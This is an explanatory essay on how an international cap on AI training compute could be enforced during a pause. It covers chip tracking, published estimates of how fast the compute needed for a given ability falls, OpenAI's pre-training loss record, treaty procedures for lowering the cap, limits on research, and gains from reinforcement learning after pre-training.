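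The chip industry is concentrated enough to make this feasible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's domestic supply chain produces some notable AI chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so inspectors would need access there too. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for frontier chips will remain infeasible for the next few years because such factories are so large and complex.

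The draft agreement would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. Member countries could normally buy AI chips from one another, and the technical body would track each sale. Sales to other countries would normally be refused. The United States and China could also limit how many chips the world makes each year. Otherwise a country might stockpile chips while in the agreement, then withdraw and train a dangerous model before anyone could stop it.

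Barnett considers chips that factories haven't made yet considerably easier to track than those already sold. The world has about 20 million frontier chips, so tracking the existing ones is a large task. Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips will remain a problem even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 325 H100s are enough for a forbidden run, it makes no difference whether the world has 20 million other chips or 200 million.

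The number of missing chips should fall over time. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years, although an owner who couldn't replace them would have a reason to keep them running longer. The early years of a pause would therefore be the hardest to police, unless better training methods reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model faster than the missing chips wore out.

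Chip tracking also takes a great deal of work when the cluster limit is low, because many more owners have enough chips to reach it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect enforcement to cost more, even if each chip is no harder to follow. They assess only technical feasibility, not whether companies would accept the cost or whether governments would let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Barnett thinks access to military data centres could be a serious problem, because even a government with no secret AI project would have to prove that to its rivals.

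Barnett recommends that governments begin tracking chips now, before they decide whether to pause. Governments could locate existing stocks and require new chips to confirm their location to work. They could also limit small buyers' direct purchases and encourage them to rent chips through the cloud, so that most of the hardware stays in a few large data centres. Universities and small companies would keep access to AI chips, but they would depend more on the large companies that own the chips.

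## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

As training methods improve, fewer hidden chips are enough to train a forbidden model. A model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needs 325 H100s for 90 days. If the compute needed for that level of ability falls threefold a year, 108 H100s will be enough next year. If it falls sixtyfold, five or six will be enough. Barnett cites published estimates that span this range. These estimates are the basis of the strongest objection to a fixed cap, that the models that fit under it keep getting better.

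### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given ability. It is hard to observe directly because a new model usually differs from older ones in compute as well as methods. To separate the two, researchers collect models with known compute, release dates and scores, where a score can be a benchmark result or the model's loss in predicting text. They fit a formula relating the score to compute and date, then calculate how much less compute would give the same score a year later.

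Researchers often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If training methods have become three times as efficient since 2024, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024 terms.

The crudest way to estimate this rate is to compare two models. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, took about a sixth of the compute and was better, which implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell faster than about threefold a year. Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B a little over seven months later with about a fifth of the compute, which implies a fifteenfold fall a year. But Falcon was inefficient for its time, so much of that gap does not reflect progress, and estimates from a single pair can vary widely depending on the models chosen.

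### The estimate of threefold a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, whose training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. They compared how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection that researchers have long used for this purpose. Their starting point was a scaling law:

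L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

As before, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a model from a later year behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it does.

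Since compute is about 6ND, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In terms of doubling times:

1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, for example, effective compute would double every eight.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit. With it, they estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months. That is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three. The 95% interval is roughly 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. Growth in compute contributed even more to the improvement in models over the same years.

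Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from the transformer alone at about 7.2 times, or two years of progress at the average rate. The transformer is the network design, introduced in 2017, used in nearly all current language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives Ho and colleagues' figure as 60, so anyone who relies on either number should check which comparison it refers to.

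The threefold estimate could be too high. Newer models tended to be larger as well as better designed, so some of the gain attributed to better methods may have come from added compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could cut the total gain by a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues' total was about 22,000-fold over ten years. A tenth of that is 2,200-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year, which is still fast enough to undermine a fixed cap within a decade.

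### Why other estimates reach sixtyfold

The higher estimates Barnett cites are from Scher in 2025 and Ho in 2026. Most of the gap between the estimates of three and sixty probably comes from differences in what people count as progress, the largest being whether they include post-training. Ho and colleagues deliberately left it out. Benchmark scores include gains from reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, while pre-training loss doesn't.

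In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, still rose an estimated 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Measuring only loss would therefore miss about half of the progress in those models. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

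A rough calculation shows how much of the gap this could explain. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and pre-training methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. If this growth produces only 48% of the yearly rise in ability, the other 52% is worth about another nineteenfold. Better methods of both kinds would then be worth 3 × 19, or nearly sixtyfold a year. The agreement is partly luck, because the low end of Ivanov's interval gives thirteenfold and the high end gives about ten thousandfold, which is absurd. Still, the calculation shows that threefold can be a reasonable answer for pre-training and sixtyfold for the whole process.

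Better data also reduces the compute needed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much compute, and the improvement in data to using 12 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. With the data held fixed, the measured gain would have been only about 1.2-fold a year.

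The choice of models can also raise an estimate. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between good and poor training recipes from the same period. The first model to reach a score often uses more compute than necessary because its developer was in a hurry. Comparing it with the model that later reached the same score with the least compute mixes progress over time with differences between developers. Some low-compute models also learned from the outputs of models that took more compute to train, so their own training compute leaves out part of the compute needed to make them.

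The higher estimates are more relevant for setting a cap, because a cap is meant to limit what a finished model can do. An ability is equally dangerous whether it came from pre-training, better data or reinforcement learning. But these estimates may not hold for training runs as large as the cap.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers (1.6 million to 29 million parameters) and removed well-known improvements one at a time to see how much more compute the model needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped, so together with the change to the transformer they made training 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding improvements that other researchers had measured,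 Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

Gundlach and colleagues think the rest comes from improvements that help more in larger training runs. To test this, they compared the transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the size of training runs in 2017 gives a factor of 77. A later change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data also helps more in larger runs. In the researchers' reconstruction, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

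The small-scale results are direct measurements, but most of the large-scale gain is extrapolated from tiny models. Still, efficiency gains do seem to depend on scale and on the baseline, which makes a single annual rate misleading. Because developers keep training larger transformers, the transformer can appear to improve every year relative to the LSTM, even if the same models show hardly any progress over the first transformers. For a cap, progress is best measured against the methods available when it took effect, at the amount of compute it allows.

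### OpenAI's record of pre-training loss

The most striking recent evidence is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards, and thought this important enough to let competitors see OpenAI's figures.

The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss described earlier. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that the models hadn't trained on. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76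 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits a line with one bend to these data. In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

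This doesn't mean that training became more efficient seven times as fast. A lower loss can come from better methods or more compute, and developers were both improving their methods and using more compute. Separating the two effects would require knowing how much compute was used to train each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis.

The slow years may need explaining as much as the fast one. With compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, effective compute should grow fifteenfold. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which has an exponent of about 0.05, this would lower the loss by about 13% a year, or 0.12 from GPT-4's level. OpenAI's loss fell at a fifth of that rate until February 2026 and has fallen slightly faster than that rate since. The exponent is for ordinary text, so it may not apply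 to OpenAI's code, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI's pre-training fell behind the usual trend and then caught up.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gives a history that fits. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. In about March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. With the technical problems solved, the company could put its accumulated chips to use in a quick series of larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it. If it is right, much of the acceleration is a backlog clearing, and the new rate won't last.

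In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, mainly through post-training. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token, and because the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the bend in the curve might be an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

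Benchmark scores don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesized on December 5 that this is because models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so a model could get much better at that without improving as much on tasks that take pages of reasoning.

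OpenAI's record is good evidence that pre-training is still improving. Kaplan published a similar curve for Anthropic on December 4, also showing loss falling over time. But neither curve shows how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls, and neither would justify raising the estimate of that rate sevenfold.

### How abilities spread to smaller developers

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach an existing level of ability, and the performance effect is that the developers with the most compute can reach a new one. Without a cap, the largest companies therefore tend to stay ahead while everyone else catches up to those companies' earlier level.

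A cap removes much of the lead that companies get from having more chips, because a company with 100,000 chips can't put more compute into one model than a company with 1,000. The performance effect still applies at the cap, so the best legal model improves every year. Scher and colleagues expect this, which is partly why their draft restricts research as well as compute. The access effect puts old abilities within reach of unmonitored developers.

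The table shows how long it would take, at different rates of decline, for the compute needed to match Grok 4 to fall to a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a model like Grok 4 fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Further time until it needs only 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 2 years |
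| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

If the model needed only 10²² FLOP, someone with a single H100 could train it in about ten months without telling anyone. Governments would have almost a decade before this became possible if the compute needed fell threefold a year, but less than three years if it fell sixtyfold. Three years is hardly enough time to build the inspection system, let alone solve the problems the pause is for. Some plans would lower the cap over time for this reason.

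The last column may be too pessimistic. If the largest gains appear only in large runs, the compute needed for a given ability falls more slowly for people with small clusters. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. But their experiments used far less than 10²² FLOP, so they don't show how much slower the fall would be between 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP.

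### Whether these rates would continue under a cap

All the estimates come from years when developers kept training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure that the compute used in notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and suggest that this growth may explain much of what looks like steady progress in methods. If so, progress should slow once training runs stop growing.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the size of this effect with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so it calculates a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. If it had instead used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model,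 a 2.5-fold gain.

Davidson, who is asking whether AI could keep improving itself without more chips, considers the difference small, but it matters more over a long pause. After five years, methods would be about 400 times as efficient if they improved 3.3-fold a year, and about 100 times as efficient at 2.5-fold. A cap far below the frontier should slow progress further, since methods that help only in runs of 10²⁷ FLOP are of little use at 10²⁴.

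Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute fell by 90%, progress would continue at about 35% of its former speed. A rate of threefold a year would become about 1.5-fold, and sixtyfold would become about fourfold. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours regulations that restrict research compute.

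A cap on the size of each training run doesn't limit the total compute a company uses. A company with 100,000 H100s could do three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP every day, at 40% utilisation, and learn a great deal from them. It would also have more reason to do this research under a cap, because better methods would be the only legal way to train a better model. If a rule allowed the research but limited the models that could use the results, unused methods would accumulate into an overhang. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect a limit on loss to have this effect.

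Some useful experiments are too small for any inspector to notice. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes one H100 about seven hours. They warn that their gains from better data may shrink in larger models, which can make use of lower-quality text. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which would matter much less under a cap. Small experiments could therefore sustain some progress, but probably not the full rate.

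AI labour could also make up for some of the lost compute. In Tadepalli's formula, about 6.6 times as much research labour offsets a tenfold cut in research compute. Most proposals would let people keep using today's models, which already do some research work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that additional labour has already made research about twice as fast without running into a compute bottleneck, though one could still emerge later. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are of the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error.

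A cap alone would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress, but nobody has good evidence that progress would fall below threefold a year. Barnett thinks governments would need at least some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Without them, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governments could then not enforce any limit on compute.

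## Lowering the cap over time

A cap that stays the same becomes more permissive every year, because developers learn to do more with the same compute. To hold the best legal model at a constant level of ability, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as methods improve:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Here C₀ is the first cap, t is the number of years since it took effect, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. Published estimates of g range from 3 to 60, and the table applies them to a first cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

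| Yearly gain (g) | Cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10²³ | 10²² | 10²¹ | 2.0 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 years |

If the cap fell a hundredfold, to 10²² FLOP, 16 H100s running at full speed could reach it in a week. MIRI's agreement would leave clusters of that size unmonitored, so inspectors could no longer enforce the cap by visiting declared sites. A run of 10²² FLOP costs about $10,000, so the cap would then forbid projects that a university department could easily afford.

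A rough calculation shows when a single consumer graphics card might be enough, the point at which Barnett expects compute limits to fail. Suppose that a fast gaming card has a sixth of an H100's speed, or 1.65 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. In a year at 40% utilisation it would do

(1.65 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is about 1/480 of the first cap. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would therefore come within the card's reach after 5.6 years if g is 3, 2.7 years if g is 10, and 1.5 years if g is 60. Memory might delay this, since gaming cards have much less of it than an H100. But the cards also get faster. If their speed doubles every two years, 5.6 years becomes 4.3.

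The cap doesn't have to start falling immediately if it begins well below the dangerous level. Suppose training a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods of the first year. A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave a hundredfold margin, which better methods would use up in the times in the table's last column. After that, the cap would have to fall at the full rate. Nobody knows how large the margin is, so a government that waits for it to run out is taking a considerable risk.

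The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. If g is 3, Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three.

### Revision by treaty bodies

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body can change the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so the United States and China each have a veto over keeping it. The same procedure applies to the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research.

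The emergency power is fast enough. In 30 days, methods improve by about 9% if g is 3 and by 40% if g is 60. The veto is the weak point, because the cap returns to its old level if either government refuses. A government might refuse to protect its companies, or because it suspects that its rival has more efficient methods and would lose less from a lower cap.

Scher and colleagues see an advantage in requiring consensus because it also stops governments from relaxing the limits under short-term pressure. But a cap becomes less restrictive over time unless it is lowered, so a rule that makes changes harder favours looser limits. Emergency cuts would be safer if they stayed in force until both governments agreed to reverse them.

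The evidence for a change would come mainly from tests of models trained within the limits. The technical body could compare what models can do at different amounts of training compute, and check whether new prompting methods make old models much better at some dangerous task. These tests should detect progress that spreads openly despite the research restrictions. They are less likely to detect a secret discovery, because its developer would hardly use it in a run that inspectors were watching.

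A conference of all member countries would also review the whole agreement every three years. Scher and colleagues chose this interval because AI changes quickly, and they say it may need to be shorter. Members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons review it every five years but have never amended it. The draft agreement therefore separates changes to technical limits from amendments, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, so that a new cap doesn't have to wait for a conference.

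Miotti's treaty relies more on meetings, with members gathering in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. They would also negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would then adjust both the cap and the lower threshold for regulation. The treaty states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time because of better algorithms and discoveries such as new prompting techniques. But its article on revising the thresholds contains no formula for lowering them, no standard of evidence and no voting rule. Until the agency exists, a country that wants a higher cap could prolong the discussion.

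How much a delay matters depends heavily on g. The table shows the factor by which the effective compute of the largest legal run would grow if the cap stayed unchanged.

| Time without a change | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 years | 27 | 1,000 | 216,000 |

Annual meetings could work if g is about 3. Governments could set each year's cap at a third of the level needed on the first day, and it would still be low enough on the last. If g is 60, they would have to set it at a sixtieth of that level, which would forbid a lot of harmless work.

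A late cut can't undo what developers have already trained. MIRI's draft limits training runs, so a model trained legally would stay legal after a cut. Miotti's treaty also covers possession and use, so every cut would outlaw some existing models, but often ones weaker than the new models it still allowed. Suppose g is 3 and the cap falls to 3 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. A model trained in the first year with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would become illegal, while a new model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP would be allowed, even though it would probably be better.

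Miotti's treaty bans human-level AI outright and lets each country adopt stricter rules based on other measures, such as benchmark scores. Both provisions protect against a late change to the cap. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an earlier proposal for an international AI laboratory, warned that a compute threshold may become unviable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper. It called for the laboratory's monitoring to be flexible enough to allow for this.

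### A cap in effective compute

Governments could avoid repeated votes by setting the cap in effective compute. The permitted number of FLOP would then be

permitted FLOP = cap in effective compute / G

where G is the total gain in efficiency since the reference year. If the cap is 10²⁴ in 2026 terms and methods are five times as efficient by 2028, the largest permitted run in 2028 is 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

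In the simplest version, the treaty sets a fixed yearly rate, g, so that G equals gᵗ after t years. Developers would know the limit years in advance, and no government could block a cut. But the rate might be wrong. If g is set at 3 and the true rate is 10, the effective compute of the largest legal run grows 37-fold in three years. If g is set at 10 and the true rate is 3, the cap after three years is 37 times lower than necessary. The second mistake is easier to correct, because governments can raise a cap but can't reliably withdraw a dangerous model.

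A technical body could instead measure G by training models with old and new methods and comparing their abilities. The comparison would need runs close to the size of the cap, because some improvements help much more in large runs. The result would also depend on whether the body counted post-training and better data. The cap after two years would differ by a factor of 400 between g = 3 and g = 60. Governments that would have disputed the cap would dispute the measurement instead, and letting them veto the measurement would bring back the problem the scheme was meant to solve.

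An average value of G would also fit many developers badly, given the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found. Inspectors could assess each developer's methods separately and allow fewer FLOP to those with better ones. An ordinary cap encourages developers to look for better methods, but under an individual cap in effective compute, a better method would reduce the developer's allowance and leave its model no more capable. Developers would therefore have less reason to look for such methods and more reason to hide any they found.

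Even a perfect measurement of training efficiency would leave out improvements that let a finished model do more without further training. The best system available under the cap could therefore still improve.

### A cap that rises between cuts

Another design has the cap rise slightly every day on a published schedule. If someone discovered a way to train with less compute, an international board of neutral experts would vote to lower the cap, using a fast procedure fixed in advance. Inspectors would test the largest models during training and could pause a run that looked dangerous.

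The daily rise is meant to prevent an overhang. If governments hold the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP for ten years and then remove it, developers can immediately start runs a thousand times larger, using everything they have learned in the meantime. A cap that climbed from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ over the same ten years would rise by 0.19% a day, or double every year. Inspectors could then test each slightly larger model before anyone trained the next.

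A cap that rises on schedule unless a board intervenes makes sense as a way to end a pause, once researchers have some evidence that they can control stronger models. It has a serious weakness during the pause, because the cap keeps rising if the board acts late. If the cap doubled and training methods became three times as efficient each year, the effective compute of the largest legal run would grow sixfold a year. The board would have to cut the doubled cap to a sixth every year to keep effective compute constant.

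A single discovery may not give the board enough reason to lower the cap. Many improvements are small, and a board waiting for a breakthrough might miss a long series of them. The board would also depend on hearing about discoveries from people who would lose by reporting them. Measuring total progress regularly, and cutting the cap automatically if the board failed to meet, would be safer than voting on each discovery.

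### Limits on research and hardware

Several advocates have concluded that lowering the cap is not enough. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a long pause is impossible without it. If research were not restricted, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

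They worry more about sudden discoveries than about steady progress, because sudden discoveries might come with little warning. Inspectors might learn of another innovation as valuable as the transformer only after someone had used it. A completely different approach to AI, such as one modelled on the brain, might also need so little compute that no practical cap would stop it.

Limits on compute would probably not stop algorithmic research by themselves. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced each one. About half would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3. About half would also have been possible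 with only eight H100s, half the number that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored.

The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. One H100 could repeat them in 28 hours at 40% utilisation. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing some of them required many chips for a short time.

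These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute the researchers used. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median requirement will be about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a strict limit on research compute might then slow progress more than it would have in the past. But researchers with less compute might waste less of it, or concentrate on methods that suit small runs. Barnett concludes that caps need legal restrictions on research to support them.

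MIRI's draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips or better ways to make them. A division of the technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

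To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects and track their employment. Auditors from both countries would work inside high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories. Each government would have to set penalties and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

PauseAI is more tentative. For the longer term, it suggests considering limits on publishing training algorithms and methods for getting more out of existing models. It worries that people will eventually be able to train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. It says governments could ban the publication of dangerous methods, much as they ban illegal pornography.

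A publication ban would be less intrusive than MIRI's restrictions and would slow the spread of new methods to small developers. But the company that made a discovery could still use it to train a stronger model under the cap. The ban would also make it harder to decide how far to lower the cap, since much of the evidence about g comes from published methods and models.

PauseAI would also consider limiting hardware progress, including advances in chip design, manufacturing and new kinds of computer. This would matter in a long pause. By the gaming-card calculation, a card whose speed doubled every two years would, after about 18 years, be able to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in one year, even if training methods stopped improving. More efficient chips would also use less electricity, making a secret data centre easier to hide.

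### Whether research limits could work

Enforcement is the most obvious difficulty. A researcher needs far less equipment than a developer training a frontier model, and Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified research programmes, including those unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but concede that work on a different approach to AI might involve only a few people with ordinary computers.

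*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that governments rarely try to monitor or steer research on algorithms, partly because of concerns about innovation and their own capacity for oversight. Restricting this research could do a lot of damage to science, because it is hard to separate general methods from applications. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on machine translation, so a rule that permitted research on particular applications might have allowed their work. A rule strict enough to stop it would also have stopped much ordinary research.

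Restrictions on publication also raise questions about free speech. Since 1946, American law has automatically classified information about nuclear weapons, even when a private citizen produces it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

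Supporters reply that only a small group of people would need close attention. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Most researchers want legal, paid work, so ending the funding and publication of dangerous research could have a large effect even if enforcement were imperfect. But the group could grow during a pause that lasts decades, because tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and some could become experts.

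Research limits can be useful without stopping all progress. If they reduced g from 3 to 1.5, a hundredfold margin would last 11 years instead of four, and at 1.25 it would last about 20. But if g started at 60 and fell to 4, the margin would last just over three years. Research limits could therefore make a slowly falling cap workable, but a partial ban may not be enough if the higher estimates of progress are right.

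Barnett accepts that the limits would slow science and delay benefits as well as risks, but thinks some loss of speed is probably worth it for safer and less destabilising development. People who share MIRI's view of the danger will find this persuasive, particularly if the alternative is to monitor everyone's home computer, but for those who think the danger is remote, the harm to research is a strong reason to reject a long pause altogether.

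The case for these limits also weakens once AI systems can do the research themselves. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective then, and inspectors would have to monitor inference as well.

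## Abilities added after pre-training

Even if governments lowered the cap as fast as training methods improved, models could still become more capable. Developers can train a base model further, mostly by reinforcement learning, and anyone who runs the resulting model can let it compute for longer on each task. A cap on training compute can count the further training, but it does not limit the compute used to run the model.

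### How reinforcement learning produced reasoning models

In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such a model by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. After enough attempts, the model gets better at splitting a problem into parts, catching its own mistakes and trying another approach.

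Researchers express improvements like this as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to raise training compute to get the same result without the new technique. In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Davidson and colleagues used this measure to review techniques such as giving models tools, prompting them better and choosing the best of several answers. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, while any fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, puts the gain for reasoning models at about tenfold on three tests of science and mathematics. On tests like those, a reasoning model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would do about as well as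 an older kind of model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

Much of that gain appears only when the model produces more tokens. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord separated the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the earlier model it was probably built from. Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far the earlier model fell below that line. This gap is the benefit of reinforcement learning when both models use the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement came from reasoning that was up to 30 times as long.

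| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These figures come from one pair of models, and Ord had to assume that the first was the base for the second. Two Epoch AI researchers, using the same data, had attributed about half to each effect. The two effects also depend on each other, since reinforcement learning trained the model to make good use of a longer chain. Once a developer has released a model with that skill, though, users can apply the skill without any more training.

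### How much training compute reinforcement learning takes

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on it as generally small compared with pre-training. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that the company had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, puts Grok 4's post-training at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. If post-training took half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole model, as the chart suggests, it would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On either figure, post-training alone used at least a hundred times as much compute as MIRI would allow for an entire training run.

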